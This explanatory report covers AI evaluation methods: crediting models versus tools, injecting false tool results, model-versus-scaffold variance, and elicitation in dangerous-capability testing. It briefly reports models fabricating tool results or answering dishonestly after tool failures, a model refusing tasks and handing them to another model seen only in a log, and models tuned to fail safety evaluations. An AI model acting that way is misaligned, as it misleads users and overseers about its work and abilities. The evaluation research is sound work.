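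For each correct answer, the log should help settle three points.

| Question | Credit to the model | Credit to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the method? | It decided to use code without a hint | The system prompt told it to use code |
| Who wrote the method? | It wrote the program | The developer supplied a finished function |
| Who caught the errors? | It noticed a wrong result and fixed the cause | The interpreter stopped with an error message, or the scaffold retried automatically |

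Suppose two models are asked to count the letter r in a word. One follows an instruction to call `count_letter` and copies the result. The other has only a general interpreter, so it writes a program, then revises it to convert the word to lower case first so that it doesn't miss a capital R. Both answer correctly, but the second transcript is much better evidence that the model understands the problem.

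Evaluators can also use the log to check whether the model used the tool at all. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Flash inventing a result without calling any tool, although its instructions required it to call a verification tool first. In another case, a model noticed that a word-counting tool was missing and told the user, but went ahead with the later steps anyway. Evaluators therefore need to record separately whether a model noticed a problem and whether it acted on it.

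### Returning a false result

Evaluators can test more directly how much a model depends on a tool by replacing the tool's result with a false one before the model sees it, then observing what the model does next.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In some trials, the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in others it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had changed nothing, partly because the tasks produced real errors of their own. The 58.8% figure therefore greatly overstates how well the models detected wrong values.

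Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often than similar models without reasoning, but they changed their plan more often. The two groups recovered about equally well.

Silent errors can also reveal differences that ordinary scores hide. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave models small data tables to analyse and altered the tools' output but not the tables. In one example, the tool attached the highest revenue to the wrong shop, a mistake the model could have found by checking the original rows. The table below gives the success rates of two models on 34 numerical tasks, using three common agent scaffolds.

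| Scaffold | GPT-5.4-mini, true results | GPT-5.4-mini, altered results | Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results | Claude Sonnet 4.6, altered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 32% | 100% | 68% |
| smolagents | 97% | 62% | 97% | 85% |
| AutoGen | 100% | 53% | 100% | 82% |

The two models tied in every scaffold when the tools worked, but Claude led by 23 to 36 points when the tool results were altered. Some of this lead may come from differences in which tools the models called, because the scores include runs in which a model never received an altered result.

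Tao and Yin also found that checking a result doesn't always lead to recovery from an error. When they altered only the first result, running the task a second time helped a good deal, even without an instruction to check anything. When they altered later results too, models sometimes checked, received another false value and accepted it. An evaluator who wants to credit a model with catching an error should therefore include a plain second attempt for comparison.

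The evidence on warnings is mixed. Kraishan found that telling the model to check each result made no difference to detection. Sethi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied tools that returned unusable values, such as empty or redacted ones. Models never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error, but did so in up to 45.3% of cases when it reported "ok". Requiring the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded before it answered cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. These findings are compatible because the faults Sethi studied were visible in the returned text, so the model could catch them by reading carefully. A plausible wrong number can look normal until the model compares it with something else.

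For letter counting, an evaluator could have the tool return four kinds of result: the true count, an error message, an impossible count such as 14 for a ten-letter word, and a count that is off by one. A model needs only a rough idea of the word's length to reject the 14, but it needs some independent way of counting to reject the count that is off by one. Invented words are best for this test because they rule out a memorised answer.

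When a model accepts a wrong count from a tool, this is weak evidence that it can't count. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time by itself, the tool is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the tool is right in 0.99 × 0.60, or 59.4%, of cases, and only the model is right in 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.4%. When just one of them is right, it is the tool more than 99% of the time, so trusting the tool is reasonable. Accepting the wrong count is more worrying if the same model scores close to 100% with reasoning, because it could have checked the count and didn't.

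### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 letter-counting questions to a strong model, a weak model and a fixed script. The models first answer without reasoning or tools, and then with a general code interpreter. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Alone | With the interpreter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 40% | 95% | 55 points |
| Weak model | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
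| Gap between the models | 30 points | 5 points | |
| Fixed script, no model | – | 85% | |

On the strict view, the models' scores are 40% and 10%. On the system view, 95% and 90% correctly describe the two systems. On the conditional view, the verdict depends on which ability is in question. The interpreter does the counting, so 95% doesn't measure the strong model's ability to count letters. It is a better measure of the model's ability to turn a question about letters into a working program.

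The gap shrank because the interpreter did the part of the task where the models differed most. This doesn't make the models equally capable in general, and the gap might be as wide as before on tasks where the interpreter doesn't help. But for someone who only needs to count letters, the weak model with an interpreter is nearly as good as the strong one.

The interpreter removed 55 of the strong model's 60 points of error (92%) and 80 of the weak model's 90 (89%). The weak model had more room to improve, so its larger gain doesn't show that it is better at using tools.

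The script's 85% shows that most of these questions need no language model once a person has written the script. But the strong model still had to read each question and write a program, work the script's author had done in advance, and the model and the script may have succeeded on different questions. The 85% therefore can't be treated as the tool's contribution to the model's 95%.

The most informative questions are the 150 that the script got wrong. The strong model made 50 mistakes in all, so it solved at least 100 of these questions. The weak model made 100 mistakes, so it solved at least 50. Depending on which questions they missed, either model could have solved all 150, or the strong model could have solved twice as many as the weak one. The evaluator should therefore compare the results question by question. If the script failed because the questions used unusual wording, these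 150 test language understanding much better than the other 850.

The scores don't show whether the models did badly alone because of the tokenizer, poor counting or too little computation before answering. A run with reasoning but no tools would help. If it raised the strong model to 94% and the weak one to 30%, the strong model could do the task without the interpreter, which would mainly save it tokens. The weak model would still depend on the interpreter for most of its success. These results would greatly change the conclusion about the strong model, even though the scores with tools stayed the same.

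### What each pattern of results supports

Each claim below applies to the questions and conditions that the evaluator tested.

| Pattern of results | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High score without reasoning or tools, including on invented words | The model can count letters with very little computation |
| Low score without reasoning, high score with it, no tools | The model can count letters when it has room to write out the steps |
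| Low score without tools, high score with an interpreter, and the model chose and wrote the method | The model can solve the task by programming, but may not be able to count letters itself |
| Low score with an interpreter, high score with a purpose-built function | The model can recognise the task and use a ready-made method, but can't reliably find or write one |
| A weaker model nearly matches a stronger one when both have the same tools | The two systems are about equally good at this task, whatever the difference between the models |
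| A fixed script nearly matches both models | Most of the questions are poor tests of a model that has tools |
| The model rejects counts that are off by one much more often than true counts | The model has some way of checking the count without the tool |
| The model accepts false counts | The model relies on the tool in these conditions, but might be able to count without it |
| Low score even with reasoning and the correct spelling supplied | The model probably lacks the ability to count letters, unless some other obstacle remains |

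## Measuring how much of a score comes from the scaffold

An evaluator with one model can switch its tools off and on and compare the scores. Public leaderboards for agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) rarely allow this. They list systems from different teams, and each system's score depends on both its model and its scaffold. If one system beats another by five points, the cause may be a better model, a better scaffold or a lucky run. In 2026, several research groups tried to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from scaffolds. The estimates range from about 1% to 87%, depending on the data used.

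### Splitting the variation into four parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, set out the method clearly. Every model runs in every scaffold, the same number of times and on the same tasks. The score of model m in scaffold h on run s is then

yₘₕₛ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ.

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect αₘ is the model's average over all scaffolds minus μ, and the scaffold effect βₕ is the scaffold's average over all models minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of a pair's average after subtracting μ, αₘ and βₕ, so it is positive when a scaffold suits a model unusually well. The noise εₘₕₛ is a single run's score minus the average for its pair. The share of the variation due to each of αₘ, βₕ, γₘₕ and εₘₕₛ is the sum of its squares over all runs, divided by the total of the four sums.

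In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models twice in each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved scaffold summarised old steps and retried failed calls. The full scaffold also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Each cell in their grid of results gives the percentage of tasks solved in the two runs.

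| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model average | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52, 53 | 57, 56 | 66, 65 | 58.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55, 55 | 59, 58 | 64, 63 | 59.0 | +0.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52, 52 | 59, 59 | 61, 60 | 57.2 | −0.9 |
| Scaffold average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 | |
| Scaffold effect | −4.9 | −0.1 | +5.1 | | |

From the averages alone, GLM-5.1 should score 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06, or about 63.2, in the full scaffold. It averaged 65.5, so the interaction is +2.3. Its two runs scored 66 and 65, so the noise is half a point on either side of that average.

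The squared scaffold effects add up to 50.0, and each effect applies to six runs, which gives 300.1. The other sums follow in the same way.

| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 10.1 | 3% |
| Scaffold | 300.1 | 87% |
| Interaction | 32.6 | 9% |
| Noise | 3.0 | 1% |

The noise estimate here measures only the variation between repeated runs on the same 100 tasks. A different 100 tasks might put another model ahead, since less than two points separate the model averages. Repeated runs are still essential, because one run per pair isn't enough to tell interaction from noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for running each pair only once or twice.

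### Why every model has to run in several scaffolds

Suppose model A is tested only in scaffold X and scores 60%, while model B is tested only in scaffold Y and scores 50%. A may be 10 points better than B, X may be 10 points better than Y, or A may be 20 points worse than B but have a scaffold that is 30 points better. The two scores fit all three explanations equally well. Running A in Y and B in X would help tell them apart.

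More tasks would not. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure how dependably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1. With an unlimited number of tasks, their formula reduces to

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / number of scaffolds),

where V is the variance of each effect. If the two variances are equal, reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four, however many tasks the benchmark has.

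Applying the full formula to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard gave reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems, but 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the gap between the two kinds of ranking is large. These leaderboards are therefore much more trustworthy for choosing a system to buy than for finding out which model is best.

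### Coding agents on public leaderboards

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied a similar method to public results in November 2026. The data included 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, each on all 500 tasks. Bulut's model assumes that

log-odds of solving a task = ability of the system − difficulty of the task,

and splits ability into a part for the model, a part for the scaffold and a part for the particular pair. The last part also absorbs noise and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the scaffold.

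| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs only | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs only | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The split in the top row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. Most runs are therefore like A in X and B in Y. They measure the ability of the whole system, but the division between model and scaffold comes mainly from statistical assumptions about how their effects are distributed.

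To get the crossed runs, Bulut repeatedly removed any run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model. This left ten models and ten scaffolds. The new split is more trustworthy but imprecise, with 95% intervals of 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold. The scaffold's interval still includes the original 38%.

The scaffold's share fell mainly because the ten remaining models differed much more from one another. The estimated variance between models rose from 1.66 to 5.11, while the variance between scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, is better evidence that models matter more than scaffolds on such leaderboards. More than half of its models ran in several scaffolds, and the interval for the scaffold's share over all runs is only 4% to 14%.

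Even a leaderboard that covers many combinations of models and scaffolds doesn't show how much a scaffold would change the score of a randomly chosen model, because teams choose the two together. Leaderboards can also contain bad data. Bulut found two SWE-bench runs whose task results contradicted their reported scores, and including them would have made the variance attributed to model-scaffold pairs more than five times as large.

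### The case that scaffolds matter more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued in May 2026 that for leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks. They want every published score to come with a description of its scaffold. Some of their evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a scaffold called SWE-Agent but 34% in one called HAL Generalist. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini dropped by nearly 48 percentage points.

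A drop of 34 points is 17 of the 50 tasks, too many to plausibly be chance. But SWE-Agent was designed for finding and editing files in code repositories, so the comparison is between a specialised scaffold and a general one. It shows how much of a model's capability a poorly suited scaffold can hide, but two well-suited scaffolds would probably differ less.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simplest scaffold, ReAct, where the model alternates between thinking and acting. It scored 84% in a scaffold that has it plan, act and rate its own progress in separate roles. This 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a fault in the provider's software, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts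 are counted as wrong. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only six points across the scaffolds.

Tools may explain much of Opus's gap. ReAct had no text editor and a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, whose tools were identical. In Starace's regression, those two scaffolds improved on ReAct by nearly the same amount for Opus, 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds. Starace's data can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the planning.

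The evidence from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, is weaker. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 15 tasks in each of four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. But if all four scaffolds were equally good and the model had a 50% chance of passing each task, each score would have a standard error of 0.13, and the best and worst of the four scores would still differ by about 0.27 on average. The researchers also say that the noise was about as large as the differences.

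They also built a benchmark, ComtradeBench, on which the model made no difference with the original scaffold. Systems have to download trade records page by page, retry failed requests and remove duplicates, and the original scaffold did all of this for the model. On one task, seven models from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Fable 5 submitted exactly the same data. On the published leaderboard, a script without a language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for the leading models. When the seven models had to do the work themselves, their accuracy on that task ranged from 0 to 100%. The model's share of the variation in scores therefore depends on how much of the work the scaffold leaves to it.

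### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing ranges with variances. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) also used the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and found that the same model's score could vary by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds. This is compatible with Bulut's 14%, which is a share of variance. The scaffold variance of 0.85 means a standard deviation of 0.92 in log-odds. On a task that an average system solves half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance to about 72%. That is a large improvement, and scaffolds account for a small share of the variance only because models vary even more. A model one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance to about 91%.

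A maximum range also picks out the most extreme case. It includes noise and interaction, and it tends to grow as researchers try more scaffolds.

Comparing variances instead of spreads exaggerates how much more the model affects the score than the scaffold does. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a general scaffold called Terminus-2 and in its own developer's scaffold. The best and worst models differed by 0.451 and the best and worst scaffolds by 0.087, a ratio of 5.2. Squaring turns the same result into a ratio of about 27 between variances.

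A small scaffold share can also hide large effects that cancel out. Shi and colleagues selected 82 difficult tasks, called Harbor-Index, and ran nine models once in Terminus-2 and once in a "native" scaffold. Their published pass rates give shares of about 93% for the model, 1% for the scaffold, and 6% for interaction and noise together. Yet GPT-5.5 solved 16 tasks in Terminus-2 and 23 in its native scaffold, Codex, which is over 40% more. Three other models did slightly worse in their native scaffolds, which pulled the average difference towards zero. The "native" runs also used three different scaffolds, and six of the models ran in Claude Code although other developers made them.

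The choice of models has an even larger effect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately picked three that were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and wrote scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, so the model's share was almost certain to be small. If the differences between the model averages in their grid were ten times as large, about 18 points from best to worst, the model's share would rise from 3% to 75% and the scaffold's would fall from 87% to 22%, even though the scaffolds would add exactly as many points as before.

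Wang and colleagues found such a reversal in real data. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and noise for 18%. In the group of tasks that required finding facts in long patient histories, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much when only the three models in their main table were included.

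In that study's traces, the share of runs that delivered any answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 points on the patient histories and a set of clinical calculations. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only two to six points.

A factor's share of the variance also depends on which other factors are included in the total. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the task explains 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeds, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Bulut's figure for the model is much higher, at 81%, but it leaves out the differences between tasks. In both analyses, the model accounts for several times as much variance as the scaffold.

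Together, the studies suggest that the model usually matters more than the scaffold when models differ widely in ability. When models are close, it seems the scaffold can determine their ranking, though it doesn't always. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in three scaffold settings. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on Terminal-Bench in one scaffold and lost to it by as much as 30 points in three others.

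### An experiment that would isolate the tokenization gap

None of these results shows how much a scaffold helps by making up for the tokenizer. Most of the studies swap whole scaffolds, which differ in their prompts, memory, tools and retry rules at once. Wang and colleagues used MH-Lab, a simple scaffold in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. Without summaries of earlier steps, for example, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on browser tasks fell by 39 points. But they tested only summaries, planning and the way tools appear to the model, none of which gives a model the letters in a word. Their tasks also don't separate character-level work from the rest.

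A suitable experiment could use four versions of one minimal scaffold that differ only in a single tool.

| Version | What the tool does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – |
| Echo | Returns the word unchanged | An extra step and extra tokens |
| Speller | Returns the word with its letters separated | The same, plus the letters |
| Interpreter | Runs any program the model writes | Letters, counting and other computation |

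Several models would answer the same letter-counting questions in all four versions, with repeated runs. Each version with a tool would require one call, so that the results don't depend on whether a model thinks of asking for help. The share of the interpreter's benefit that separate letters can provide is then

(speller − echo) / (interpreter − echo).

If a model scored 50% with the echo, 70% with the speller and 95% with the interpreter, the speller would account for 20 of the 45 points that the interpreter adds over the echo, or 44%. The rest would come from counting or other computation. The evaluator should repeat the experiment with reasoning on and off, because reasoning can change how much separate letters help.

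Two additions would test whether a gain from the speller comes from getting around the tokenizer or only from the list-like format. The first is a set of matching questions about whole words, such as how often "red" occurs in a list of ten words. The speller shouldn't help with these, so a gain would suggest a cause other than tokenization. The second is a pair of models with the same training, except that one reads bytes and the other reads tokens. If the speller repairs a tokenization gap, it should help the token model much more. With 1,000 different words, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be at most about 2.2 percentage points if their errors were independent.

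To apply this to a gap like Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34 points, an evaluator would add only the speller to the weaker scaffold and rerun the benchmark. If the speller narrowed the gap more than the echo tool does, the difference would be the part of the gap that access to separate letters can close. On a coding benchmark, that part may well be close to zero, since most of the work is finding and fixing faults rather than handling single letters.

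## What to measure in a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-protected computer network. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. An attacker doesn't care whether the model or its code interpreter did the work, so the evaluation should mainly measure what a capable user could get from the whole system.

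### What the results decide

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. Researchers set a capability threshold, the level at which a model would make severe harm significantly easier to cause than existing tools do. Testing the harm itself is often unethical or too expensive, so they give the model safer tasks that call for similar abilities. If it does badly, the developer can make an "inability safety case", an argument that the model is safe to release because it lacks the ability. Once the model reaches the threshold, this argument fails, and the developer has to add safeguards such as monitoring or limits on who can use the model. If an evaluation misses an ability, the developer could therefore release the model without the safeguards it needs.

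OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that "with the right tools and access" the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its protections in response to what the model could do with tools.

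Safeguards can also hide an ability from an evaluator. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A low score for Fable 5 on a cybersecurity test could reflect the safeguards more than the underlying model's ability.

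### Elicitation and when to stop

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability. Shah and colleagues define its target as the score the model could reach if someone put in about as much further work as a motivated bad actor would. That work can include better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (a little extra training) and more computation while the model answers.

Shah and colleagues give three reasons for active elicitation. Someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Users with only ordinary access may discover new techniques after release. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to pass an evaluation with a model adjusted to fail those particular tasks. The gains can be large. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand that used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to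 improve performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

Some further improvement is always possible, so there is no natural place to stop. An evaluator could put in more effort than any likely attacker would, but Shah and colleagues consider this too conservative and a poor use of resources. They leave open how much effort is right.

METR (2024), a research group that evaluates AI models, recommends that evaluators stop trying to improve a model's performance only when they know of no easy way to improve it dramatically. Ideally, another team should then try to prove them wrong. The evaluators first improve the system on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks and sort the failures into three kinds.

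| Kind of failure | Example | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix would work on nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off the instructions | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model gets mental arithmetic wrong where it has no alternative | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: a fix is easy here but may cause trouble on other tasks | The model does mental arithmetic when it could have used code | Fix it, or leave it after a reasonable attempt on the practice tasks |

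A letter-counting error could belong in any of these rows. It is a real failure if the model had no interpreter and users wouldn't have one either, a tradeoff if the model had one and didn't use it, and arguably spurious if the evaluator forgot to provide one. The right row depends on which threat the evaluation covers. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses, and had not used them in a full evaluation before publishing them.

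Evaluators also have to decide how much computation to allow an agent. *More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, argues that an agent's capability is a curve of score against token budget, not a single score. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on capability. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of narrow cybersecurity problems needed at least 10 million tokens. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

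In AISI's tests on two longer simulated attacks, raising the token budget from 10 to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, which AISI notes takes no particular technical skill. But evaluators can't keep adding tokens indefinitely. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. On a health benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI is now trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking when more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks.

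### A four-step example

Suppose a harmful task has four steps, and a failure at any of them ruins the whole attempt. Three steps need planning and technical knowledge, and the model succeeds at each 90% of the time. The remaining step requires an exact edit to a long string. The model gets it right 5% of the time without tools and 98% of the time with a code interpreter. All these numbers are invented. If the steps are independent, the chances of completing the task are

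without tools: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.036, or about 4%;

with tools: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.714, or about 71%.

The model scores 4% even though it can already do the three steps that take expertise, because a tokenization gap makes it fail the string edit. A short program or a patient person could do that edit for it. The score therefore hides nearly all of the model's ability and is weaker evidence for an inability safety case than it looks. Biology benchmarks such as LABBench2 and ABC-Bench also contain tasks that depend on exact sequences.

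The gap also hides differences between models. A weaker model that succeeds half the time at each of the three expert steps would complete the task 0.6% of the time without tools and 12% with them. The two models are therefore 3 points apart without tools and 59 points apart with them. With 100 attempts each, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The interpreter widens the difference here because it does the part that both models are equally bad at. In the earlier letter-counting example, it narrowed the difference because it did the part where the models differed.

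Giving partial credit for each step helps, but only if the evaluator accounts for the order of the steps. AISI counts completed steps in its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where the average at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the four-step example, if an attempt ends at the first failure, the stronger model without tools completes an average of 2.5 steps when the string edit comes last but only 0.2 when it comes first, even though its abilities are the same. The evaluator can avoid this problem by starting some attempts at each step, with the earlier steps already done correctly.

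A user can also try again. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, 20 attempts without tools would produce at least one success 52% of the time. But errors caused by the tokenizer may not be independent, because the same string normally produces the same tokens each time. If the 5% means that the model always succeeds on one string in twenty and always fails on the rest, then 20 attempts at one task would produce a success only about 5% of the time. Evaluators should therefore test many different strings and repeat each one several times.

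### Two mistakes, and the case for a second score

Testing without tools can understate the risk, as the example shows. But crediting the model with everything the system achieves distorts forecasts and comparisons.

Suppose a company reports 4% for last year's model, tested without tools, and 71% for this year's, tested with them. The chart would show a sudden jump even if the two models were identical. Testing only with tools can also hide a real change. If a new model learned to make the string edit unaided 98% of the time, the score with tools would stay at 71%, although the model would be much more capable wherever it had no interpreter.

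AISI has measured a similar distortion from computing budgets. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. One recent model's horizon in cybersecurity rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A forecaster who mixed the two budgets, or didn't know which one a chart used, could badly misjudge the rate of progress.

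These are good reasons to report the model's score without tools next to the system's score. The difference also shows what a safeguard would have to block. In the example, switching off the product's interpreter would seem to cut success from 71% to 4%, but it would give much less protection than that because a user could still ask the model for a program and run it on a laptop.

Evaluators should use the score with tools to decide which safeguards a model needs, and test single steps without tools to help explain that score. A few hundred short questions about string edits take little effort and would identify the 5% step. Repeating the whole expensive evaluation without tools is harder to justify. Code interpreters are free and nearly everywhere, so hardly any attacker would lack one, and the time would probably be better spent on stronger elicitation.

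### What the rules and guidelines say

The most detailed official text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter covers models, not complete AI systems, but says companies should consider the software around a model and the computing resources available to it, as far as they can foresee them. Companies that sign the code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market.

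The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. According to the European Commission's text, a company must match the elicitation that relevant misusers could carry out, and it must match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use includes planned products and known uses of similar models, unless the company can rule out a similar use of its own model. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It doesn't require a separate score without tools, though it mentions varying individual parts of an evaluation as one way to show that a result is valid.

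A company can reduce its duties under the Code by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the old one's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The two models in the four-step example score 0.6% and 4% without tools, so they might appear to meet this condition, even though the systems built on them succeed 12% and 71% of the time. The Code's requirements for adequate elicitation and a wide safety margin should prevent this, but only if the company also applies them to the comparison.

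The Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

Companies' frameworks contain similar promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, quotes one that includes connecting the model to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance". The same framework says that the resources for elicitation should reflect those of the actors in each threat scenario. The review gave this part 75% and called for more detail on what resources the company assumes those actors have. OpenAI's framework defines its Critical cybersecurity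 threshold by what a model can achieve, and does not exclude the use of tools. A model qualifies if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

METR advises giving the model the best available scaffold and tools, including at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way to manage long tasks. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) recommends a computing budget of at least twice the cost of the human labour needed for the task. It also recommends adjusting the measured score to allow for further elicitation before comparing it with a safety threshold.

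AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists a Python interpreter, a command line and internet access among its elicitation techniques. AISI also varies the techniques to represent attackers with different skills and budgets. In its checklist, AISI asks researchers to start from an established baseline and to report failed attempts as well as successful ones, which would make the effect of a single tool easier to see.

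### What recent releases report

Scores from late 2026 often carry the label "with tools". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the Michael Dukakis Institute lists OpenAI-reported scores with tools of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.6% for Claude Opus 5. The label keeps readers from comparing a score with tools to one without, but it doesn't show whether each model had equally good tools or how much the tools contributed. Measuring that contribution requires a matching run without tools.

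Safety decisions also rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its risk assessment on the finding that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Such an argument depends on eliciting both models' capabilities equally thoroughly.

A system may even contain a second model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response. The evaluators reported separate results for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and tasks where Opus contributed. The same separation would work for tool use, but the tasks a model completes alone may be easier or cover different subjects, so the two scores can't be compared as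 if they came from the same questions.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a capability is only a claim about a test configuration if it omits how the researchers elicited the capability.

### Scaffolds and question formats can change safety scores

More scaffolding doesn't always produce a higher score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 1 October 2026) tested six models, each alone and in three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. It measured safety-related behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities, using benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests.

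Two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points on average. One let the model reason in steps with a few simple tools, and the other added a critic that checked the answer. The third scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has a separate model call answer each part, and combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

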